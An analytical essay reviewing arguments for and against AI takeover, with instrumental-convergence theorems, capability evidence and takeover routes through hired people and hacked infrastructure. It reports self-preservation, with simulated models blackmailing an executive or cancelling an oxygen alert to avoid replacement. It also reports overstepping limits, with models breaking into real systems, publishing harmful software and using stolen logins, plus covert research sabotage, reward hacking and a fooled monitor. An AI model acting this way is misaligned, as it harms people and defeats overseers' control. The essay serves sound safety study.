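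MIRI's introduction to the subject, *The problem* (2025), gives one reason for treating disaster as the default. Nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligence would want, but most of the goals it could have would be very bad for people, so not knowing its goals is no reason to assume even odds. This argument would be strong if developers picked goals at random, but they train systems on enormous amounts of human writing and behavior. Grace notes that image generators trained on photographs of faces hardly ever leave out the nose. A missing nose is easy to see, though, while a system with the wrong goals might hide them. A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven, because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Calling disaster the default assumes particular answers to all three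 questions, and nobody has shown that all of those answers are right.

### Doubts about superintelligence

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions several ways to resist Carlsmith's argument. One is to deny that anyone will be able, by 2070, to build systems strong enough to disempower humanity. The most sweeping denial is in Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), which argues that human intelligence arises from a system too complex for mathematics to model, so no computer could reproduce it. Even if they are right, Carlsmith's first premise may still hold, since it requires only a machine that is better than people at some things that bring power, not one that reproduces human intelligence.

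Thorstad's own paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), questions the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described, in which AI designs better AI at an accelerating pace. Good's argument shows that a machine could improve its successor, but not that each improvement would come faster than the last. Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before, and the first improvement takes 12 months. If each further improvement needs one and a half times as much work as the last, the next two take nine months and just under seven, and in theory an unlimited number would fit into four years. But if the work triples each time, the next two take 18 months and 27, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the research.

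Thorstad thinks the second pattern is more typical, because good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Some steps are also hard to speed up, such as building a chip factory or waiting for an experiment to finish. These are good reasons not to assume an explosion will happen, but they do not rule one out, because past research relied on a slowly growing number of humans, while a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers allow.

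In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection. They reject the idea that AI will climb a ladder of intelligence past humans, because they think people will use AI to extend their own abilities, as they have always done with tools. They predict, for example, that AI will not do much better than trained people using simple software at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. They also expect AI to take decades to change the world, because a new method takes time to put to use after it is invented. Electric motors took about 40 years to transform factories, since owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them.

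Doubts about an intelligence explosion weaken some versions of the takeover argument more than others. Carlsmith deliberately avoids relying on an explosion, and his argument could hold even if progress were gradual over decades. The doubts matter more for Yudkowsky and Soares, whose claim is about superintelligence and assumes that people will get few chances to learn from failure, because slow progress would give people more chances.

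### What AI could do by late 2026

The clearest cases of AI doing what the best humans could not are now in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about the limits of efficient computation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the release in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was also produced with AI.

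AI systems can also work on their own for much longer than they could a few years ago. The best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that one of its models, working with a single researcher, had spent 60 hours finding an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company might be a harder target.

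Models do less well at ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none met the standard it expects of employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Google researchers, tested models on questions that are easy for people. The five best models got at least 96% right on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to answer correctly every time across repeated attempts and small changes of wording.

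AI can settle the Unique Games Conjecture, yet it fails to write a report that Epoch would accept from its staff. A likely explanation is that a computer can check a proof, so a model can try thousands of approaches and learn from the ones that work. There is no similar check on whether it has picked the most important finding for a report. If that is right, AI will surpass people first at work with a clear test of success. A takeover might require both hacking and long-term political strategy. Hacking has a clear test, because an intruder either gets in or doesn't, but political strategy mostly lacks one.

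On this evidence, Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise looks too low. In 2021 he wrote that existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, which is hard to say of agents that work toward a goal for days. The premise may not be true yet, because it requires systems that can more or less fully automate work such as scientific research, and Epoch's results suggest that current systems can't. But the deadline is 2070, which is 44 years away, and in 2021 the leading example of a language model was GPT-3, which produced fluent text and could do little else.

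Superintelligence is less certain, since the models that Epoch tested could not match even its ordinary employees. The results show no sign of a fixed barrier, but the models were bad at skills that an AI would need to run AI research without people, such as judging which idea is worth pursuing. AI already writes most of the code at leading companies and does a growing share of their research, so the feedback that Good described has started in some form, though it is still unknown whether it will speed up or die out.

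Narayanan and Kapoor's case looks strongest on the speed of adoption. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that only a quarter of US businesses use AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that the share of companies seeing any effect on their operating profit was flat at 37%. Both figures are about what one would expect of a normal technology, but they are weaker evidence against takeover, since a dangerous system would not need most businesses to adopt it. Adoption by a few AI companies and a military might be enough, and the Pentagon's use of Maven in Iran shows that a military can adopt AI quickly even where mistakes kill people.

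### Would anyone build agents?

The second premise could fail even if powerful agents were easy to make. Translating a document or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require plans or an understanding of power, and perhaps a collection of specialized tools could do most valuable work. Carlsmith gave the premise a 20% chance of being false, mostly because of this possibility. He thought it would probably hold because planning is useful, training an agent may be the cheapest way to get a given skill, and planning might emerge in sophisticated systems even if no one wanted it.

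Grace accepts that companies will want goal-directed systems but doubts that they will want extremely goal-directed ones. Her scale runs from a thermostat, which pursues a goal only weakly, to a system that would buy up research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Companies gain little from more goal-directed systems if those systems tend to do things their owners hate, and Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways. She imagines an AI that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It plans and forecasts but never considers manipulating everybody's brains, because that isn't part of the behavior it learned.

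The leading developers all sell agents, which largely settles whether companies want them. The Next Web reported that by late October 2026, five large technology companies had also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on AI infrastructure. Grace's objection still applies because it is about how relentlessly the agents pursue their goals. It is now more relevant to whether agents would seek power than to whether anyone would build them.

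Competition adds another incentive. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) warn that races push developers to deploy systems before testing them properly. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses an example to show that the race may not be a prisoner's dilemma, though people often describe it as one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. Suppose a country thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival will rush, the country does better to rush too, because 50% is better than 60% and it would rather be in charge afterwards. If the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning is probably not worth that. Both sides can therefore settle on going slowly if each trusts the other to do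 the same. The example works only if both sides believe in the danger, since a government that thinks the risk is imaginary will rush regardless.

Some developers now say they want to slow down. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Companies can slow down, but so far they have not done anything that would make the second premise false.

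Certainty that companies will build powerful agents would only double Carlsmith's overall estimate from 2021, because most of the doubt in his calculation was about what the agents would do and whether people could stop them.

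## Why an AI would seek power

The usual explanation for why an AI agent would seek power over people is that power would help it achieve its goal, even a dull one. The agent would not need to feel hatred or ambition. Money, computers and more time switched on would help with almost any goal, so an agent that is good at finding means to its goal might try to get them, and people might be in its way.

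The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence is that some things make success more likely for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual candidates: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, and gaining resources, information and intelligence. Nearly all of these are forms of power, in the sense of the ability to get things done.

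Suppose an agent runs a factory that makes 1,000 paperclips a day, and its only goal is to make as many as possible by the end of the year. If it runs all year, it makes 365,000. If its owner switches it off or retrains it to make staples at the end of June, it makes only 181,000. If it gets control of a second factory at the end of June, it makes 549,000. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown, resist retraining and acquire the second factory, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive or to own property, and it would have the same reasons if it made vaccines instead.

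Whether an agent has reason to resist shutdown or retraining depends on the details of its goal, though. An agent that wanted only 100,000 paperclips would finish in April and lose nothing if its owner switched it off in June. An agent that also cared about its owner's wishes might accept retraining. Much of the debate is about which kinds of goals companies will end up giving their agents.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) recalls a more dramatic example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined a machine that turns the planet and everyone on it into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. All the damage in this example comes from how the machine pursues a harmless goal.

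### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people worry about AI seeking power because they mistakenly associate intelligence with dominance. The two went together in our ancestors, who were often violent primates, but they don't in all intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates, which suggests to them that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct, and their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

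Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence alone doesn't create a drive to dominate, but the paperclip agent doesn't have one either. It avoids shutdown only because shutdown means fewer paperclips. To answer that argument, they would have to show that developers can reliably choose a system's goals, or that power is not useful enough to be worth seeking. They mostly assume the first, and although they mention Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm people, they do not explain how developers would build it into a system.

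Language models learn from human writing, which describes many people who lie and make threats to save themselves. A model could also pick up this behavior from that writing, without having the evolved instinct behind it.

### Two routes to the wrong goal

Developers train a modern AI system, partly by rewarding behavior they like, rather than writing its goals in line by line. This training can go wrong in two ways.

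Designers may reward the wrong thing. Thorstad describes a simulated gardener whose designers wanted it to water tomatoes and rewarded it for having few dry tomatoes in view. It learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a much worse case, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives every living person tumors, because that is the fastest way to run medical trials. In both cases the system does exactly what its designers asked for, but the designers left out something they cared about.

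Even when the reward is correct, a system may learn a different goal that happens to match it during training. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it also came to value collecting keys. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it gathered those and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, then cut down whole forests where they were scarce. A more careful reward would have fixed the tree-harvesting agent, but the reward for opening chests was already correct, so the developers would have needed to train the chest-opening agent in a wider range of places.

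The mistake is easy to see in toy examples like these, but much harder to see in a large neural network, because nobody can read the network's goals directly. A system that understood its situation might also hide a goal that its developers would want to remove, for the same reason that the paperclip agent would resist making staples.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner and colleagues tried to prove mathematically something similar to what Omohundro and Bostrom had argued in words. They were partly replying to critics such as Zador and LeCun, who suspected that people were just projecting human urges onto machines.

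Their theorem is about reward functions, which give a number to every state that an agent could be in. An optimal agent does whatever earns the most reward over time. In a small example, an agent can either switch itself off permanently or stay on and then move to room A or room B, where it remains. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three endings.

| Reward for off | Reward for room A | Reward for room B | Best first choice |
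|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases, even though none of these rewards is for survival itself. It does better because it leads to two endings, while switching off leads to only one. If there were nine rooms, staying on would be best in nine cases out of ten.

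The general result covers much larger environments. Suppose one choice gives an agent a copy of every option that another choice gives it, plus some extra ones, and the two sets of options do not overlap. Then, across all the ways of shuffling any set of rewards among the states, the choice with more options is optimal at least as often as the other. Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do on average across many reward functions. If every reward in the small example is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of being off is 1/2, the average of one draw, and the power of being on is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

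Seeking power is not, by definition, optimal for most reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a later work by Turner, describes a small environment where the action that brings more power is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because gaining power there requires a detour.

The theorem assumes a finite environment, rewards that depend only on the agent's state, and an agent that behaves optimally. No real AI system meets these conditions. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this and expected later work to extend the theory to trained systems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, grants that a trained agent may not come close to maximizing its reward, and derives similar tendencies for any decision process that is easy to redirect from one target to another. Turner has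 since written on a personal website that the earlier focus on optimal agents was "misleading as an alignment frame".

Even the later version describes what happens across many possible targets. Developers do not choose targets at random, so the results cannot give the probability that a particular company's system will seek power.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) is the most detailed criticism of the step from these arguments to a takeover. He separates three claims that people tend to conflate. The weakest, which he accepts, is that power would help with many goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power. The strongest, and the only one that supports the takeover argument, is that they will pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded.

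The weakest claim does not imply the next one, because agents usually have more than one goal. Thorstad could use more money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The step to the strongest claim is even larger. Most people want a salary, few would commit a serious crime for money, and Thorstad thinks hardly anyone wants to rule the world, even ignoring the poor odds of success.

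The case for AI takeover has to show more than that AI systems will be misaligned. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. To attempt a takeover, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or value something else so much that it outweighed everything people might lose. Thorstad says that no known example of goals generalizing badly comes close to misalignment this severe, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems.

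Thorstad also thinks the older thought experiments underestimate how well modern AI understands morality. Russell's cancer story depends on a machine that takes its instructions absurdly literally. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, which was far from the best model available, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It refused, on the grounds that its aim was to save lives and not to cause needless harm. A system trained on text about nearly every area of human life is much less likely than a key-collecting agent to misunderstand what people ask for.

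This is good evidence that such a system would know what people want, but much weaker evidence that it would act on that knowledge. A model can answer an ethics question correctly and still act differently when it has a task to finish. In its September 2026 assessment of its own models, Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical.

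One of Thorstad's objections to the theorem is that resisting shutdown is not the same as taking control of humanity. A tendency to resist shutdown would explain why people might fail to stop a system that was already trying to take over, but not why it would try. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but only as a conjecture. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering humans might reduce an AI's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

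A cleverer objection is about how the argument counts states. Suppose the designers replace the off state with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a place that the agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland offers three endings and the rest of the small example still offers two rooms, Dreamland is best in three cases out of five. By the same mathematics, the agent is now more likely to give up all influence over the world. A sensible agent might treat the three endings as one because they are practically identical, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

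Thorstad adds that having many bad options does not make a bad choice likely. Somebody who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. If we randomly reassigned the values that person places on the four outcomes, a crime would rank highest three times in four. But upbringing does not assign values at random, so this figure does not show that most people who help old ladies are lucky not to be murderers.

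These objections seem right about the theorem. Counting possible goals cannot show which goals training will produce, so anyone forecasting a takeover needs evidence about training. But the objections do not show that training will work. The comparison with a decent human assumes a fair amount of success at giving machines decent values, which is what is in dispute.

### What power-seeking can predict

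Tarsney accepts part of the case for instrumental convergence and gives it a firmer basis. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities over those outcomes. To represent complete ignorance about an agent's goals, he assumes they are random. Such an agent is more likely to choose an option that lets it do everything another option does and more. If the option expands the range of possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to do so.

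Real choices are rarely so simple, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no ranking of choices by power can cover every pair and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. His proof uses two kinds of power. If there are ten possible outcomes, for example, the first kind lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each.

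An agent that would be happy with every outcome but one should choose the first kind, which guarantees its satisfaction, over the second, which carries about an 8% chance of disaster. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the second, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. We can't say which kind an agent will prefer without knowing something about its goals.

The problem goes away for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, because such power would help with almost any goal. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts the most about AI systems with a good chance of gaining it. It predicts much less about systems that face many competing powers, because trying to take over would be risky and may mean giving up other things they want. So the strength of the argument about motives depends partly on how capable AI becomes compared with the people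 and other systems around it.

Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and is unsure how hard they will be to align. Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from somebody else. If several friends are ordering pizza and each will go along with whatever anyone suggests, each has complete power over the toppings. People compete for power when they want different things and refuse to defer. But Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about, so the argument can matter even if we can't use it to predict what most systems will do.

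### A defense of the argument

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend the argument against the two objections they consider strongest. Some of their replies also apply to Thorstad's paper, which was written a year later.

One objection is that a moderate amount of power is usually enough. An AI that wants to cure a disease might do better by specializing in biology than by trying to rule the world, which has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these drawbacks would be small for a system far more capable than people. They also expect companies to give AI open-ended goals that more power always helps achieve, such as maximizing something without limit. And a system that can do many things at once doesn't have to choose between biology and power, just as people who drink water to stay alive also look after their health in other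 ways.

The other objection is that an AI may not have a single goal. Training might produce a bundle of habits that apply in different situations, much as a person often acts without working out what would be best overall. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a highly capable system would almost certainly be able to plan, and that in planning it would discover how useful power is. Even habits could lead to power-seeking if training kept the ones that worked. They concede that systems that have limited goals, or that rely more on habits than on plans, may be less drawn to extreme power than people sometimes assume.

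They also point out that many people would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely, which is nearly the opposite of what Thorstad assumes. Neither side offers much evidence. Very few people have ever had the chance, and those who came closest were not a random sample.

Their last reply does not rely on instrumental convergence. If superintelligent aliens with unknown intentions were on their way to Earth and able to destroy us, learning that every argument about their motives was flawed would not be very comforting. The comparison is fair for a system whose goals are completely unknown, but less so for one that developers have trained and tested for years, even if the tests are imperfect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the argument credible rather than established, and say that establishing it would take extensive experimental evidence.

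### Blackmail in simulated offices

Some of that evidence comes from simulations that Anthropic published in June 2025, which Salib (2025) describes in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. Anthropic had 16 leading models from several companies act as email agents at a fictional firm, in most cases with a harmless goal such as promoting American industry. In one scenario, the model learned from emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair.

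*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for models from OpenAI and xAI and 79% for one from DeepSeek. Some models blackmailed the executive even when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would share their aims.

In another scenario, the executive was stuck in a room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Salib reports that the models canceled it about 60% of the time on average. DeepSeek's model did so in 94% of runs, and only Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

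In comparison runs where nothing threatened to replace the models, they didn't blackmail anybody, so the behavior depended on having something to gain. In another scenario, a conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans was enough to make every model leak confidential documents, at rates from 4% to 100%. The models also acknowledged in their written reasoning that what they were doing was wrong. DeepSeek's model wrote that stopping the alert was "severe" and then gave its own survival as the reason for doing it. Written reasoning doesn't always show why a model acted, but this is hard to reconcile with the idea that understanding morality will keep a system from doing harm.

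The scenarios were very artificial. Anthropic said it had deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and called the setup with the trapped executive "extremely contrived". In some versions, emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change the executive's mind, which removed persuasion as an obvious alternative. The 96% rate is therefore not an estimate of how often an AI assistant would resort to blackmail in ordinary office work. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues more broadly that such experiments are unrealistic, seldom test a clear hypothesis, and often show what a model can do without showing what it tends to do.

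Models may also have noticed that they were in a test. They misbehaved less often when they suspected this, and Salib infers that models may behave worse in the real world than in experiments. That inference goes too far, because the comparison is between runs of the same contrived scenario and is weak evidence about an ordinary workplace where a model has better options.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that, after changes to training, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero in this test. The company now thinks the behavior came mainly from the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It thinks later safety training had failed to remove the behavior because that training consisted mostly of ordinary chats. This fits the suggestion that models can absorb human vices from human writing.

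The details give some support to Thorstad's optimism about teaching values. In one experiment, training a model on good behavior in similar scenarios reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to 3%. Training a model to advise people on their own dilemmas worked about as well, even though those conversations looked nothing like the test. But Anthropic says its checks still cannot rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in simulations and found several, including a model that secretly sabotaged research it objected to.

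### Four real break-ins

The models in those simulations could not hurt anyone, but in 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organizations' systems during security exercises. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases on July 30, and the September assessment added a fourth. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

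Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It tried to get money, opened an account and published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. It did all this to complete a routine exercise. Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent will seek things like money, accounts and access, and Mythos 5 sought them with no sign of malice toward the people it harmed.

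Anthropic at first mostly blamed the faulty setup, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. But by September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

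The other models were somewhat more responsive. Claude Opus 4.7 realized its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized its target was real, but it kept going in most replays. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had not yet studied it in the same depth.

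Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. The company was judging its own products, and it has asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, to investigate. The assessment leaves out a separate incident that British government testers reported. Even without concealment, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated also persuaded the monitor.

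Anthropic could not find a single cause for the break-ins, but it suspects that a major one is reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to earn rewards by cheating. If so, the break-ins are a more serious case of the same problem as the gardener with the bucket. When Anthropic simulated part of another company's break-in, none of its released models carried out the attack, but a version deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, newer models took seriously harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models took those actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real one.

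The break-ins are good evidence for the second of Thorstad's three claims, at least for some current agents, because these models pursued access and resources that nobody had offered them. The break-ins are poor evidence for the third claim, because the models sought only as much access as the exercise seemed to require, like a paperclip agent with a quota. Nothing suggests they would have kept collecting it after finding the answer. An agent with an open-ended goal, such as increasing a company's profits, would have no such stopping point.

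## How software without a body could act on the physical world

The AI models in those break-ins had no bodies, and they did all their damage on computers. But a program can email a person who is able to hurt someone physically. The objection is therefore weak when it rests only on a program's inability to attack anyone itself, though many people take comfort from that.

A better version of the objection is that software can send messages and money, but anything physical still has to go through people or their property. People can turn down a job, unplug a machine or call the police. AI systems also need people to supply their electricity, cooling and spare parts. In stating the objection, the forum post *Memetic Judo #2* includes the claim that an AI would probably not turn against humans while it depended on them to maintain its servers and power supply.

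The post also compares an AI without a body to a human dictator, who can't invade another country alone but can still change the world. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, similarly compares AIs to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. It argues that an AI with internet access can do anything a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer.

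These comparisons show that a powerful person doesn't need a strong body, but they leave out why people obey. A dictator's soldiers obey because of pay, fear and the expectation that other soldiers will obey too. The crime boss usually had a gang before going to prison. A new AI system would start without such followers, though it might not need loyalty. Technicians keep a data center running because that is their job, and they would keep doing it if they didn't know what the software was doing. So an AI's dependence on people protects against an open revolt better than against a hidden one, and it would protect less if machines learned to do the maintenance.

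### Paying and persuading people

An AI agent can already hire people to do physical work. *RentAHuman.ai* (Pereira, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a marketplace that was new in February 2026, where agents can hire people for jobs such as collecting a package or inspecting a storefront. By December, the site advertised more than 787,000 profiles of people available for hire. That figure doesn't measure how many jobs agents have placed, and much of the site is aimed at human customers who want, for example, someone to hold a sign on a busy street corner. The site shows that many people are willing to do this kind of work, but it doesn't show that agents can use their help effectively.

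In 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and workers from a partner company, Andon Labs, did the restocking. Claude ran the shop poorly and lost money. Customers talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and at one point it promised to deliver orders in person. The workers had agreed beforehand to help, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model could recruit strangers.

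Yudkowsky and Soares give two early examples of AI bringing strangers together. In one, several AI agents planned an interactive storytelling event in a San Francisco park and invited the public. They aimed for 100 people, and 23 came. In the other, hundreds of people turned up in Dublin in 2024 for a Halloween parade that did not exist. This example is weaker than it sounds, because a person ran the website with the false listing and AI only helped to write it.

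Yudkowsky and Soares's best example is users' attachment to GPT-4o. When OpenAI switched the model off in August 2025, partly to replace it with one that flattered people less, many users demanded it back, which surprised some of the company's researchers. OpenAI restored it to paying users within days. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that GPT-4o was not trying to gather supporters, and ask what a smarter system could do if it tried.

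The episode shows that people can become attached to software and act on its behalf. But complaining to a company about a product takes little effort and carries little risk, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite renewed protests from some users. Persuading someone to break the law, or to keep helping after learning what the help was for, would be much harder.

Secrets also get harder to keep as more people take part. If an agent hired 20 people, and each independently had a 10% chance of reporting something odd, the chance that nobody would report anything would be about 12%. This assumes the workers see something odd. Most of the people who worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War, for example, did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. However, the US government recruited and housed them and guarded the site, which is far more than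 an agent with a bank account could do.

### Computers that run physical equipment

Computers often control pumps, furnaces and circuit breakers, so whoever controls the computer may be able to control the equipment. Hackers did this without AI in December 2015, when they cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Power company staff drove to the substations and switched the supply back on by hand, and most customers had power again within hours.

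To do lasting harm this way, an attacker must get into a network, find a route from it to the machinery, understand how the machinery behaves, and defeat the safeguards against accidents, including mechanical safety devices and staff who can take over manually. The clearest evidence about AI concerns getting into networks.

It comes from the December test in which two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how those two models and an older one did on the network, called Zero Energy. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to build and secure the network, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its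 design. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, this one had no weakness planted for the model to find. A model started with no login details for the company's systems and had to gain administrative control of the research division's computers without human help.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's hardened cyber range. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Successful runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). A model that succeeded only half the time would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, so even this small sample is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds more than half the time.

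The bigger doubt is how closely the simulation resembled a real company, because it ran automated security software but had no security team to spot intruders and remove them. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models could have stayed hidden, kept their access or caused damage on a live network. The extra access from the setup error also gave the models a foothold, so the test is better evidence of what an intruder could do inside the network than of whether one could break in. The next version will test the two separately.

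AISI had also turned off the safeguards that limit hacking help in the public versions of the models. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search through.

The setup error probably doesn't explain the whole result. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that, according to AISI, the models can probably do more than this test measured. Progress has also been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier AISI simulation, which had weak defenses and a planted route, and it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

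The missing security team matters less if real security teams often fail to notice intruders. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes tests in which US government teams broke deep into the networks of two critical infrastructure organizations. Only one organization's defenders detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two cases can't show how common this is, but they show that intruders can go unnoticed on real networks as well as in the laboratory.

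Real software is also still a harder target in some respects. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested how well that model could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither solved any in the top category, "elite". The difficulty labels are probably rough, since GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

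AI hacking also happens outside tests. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had hacked another company on their own.

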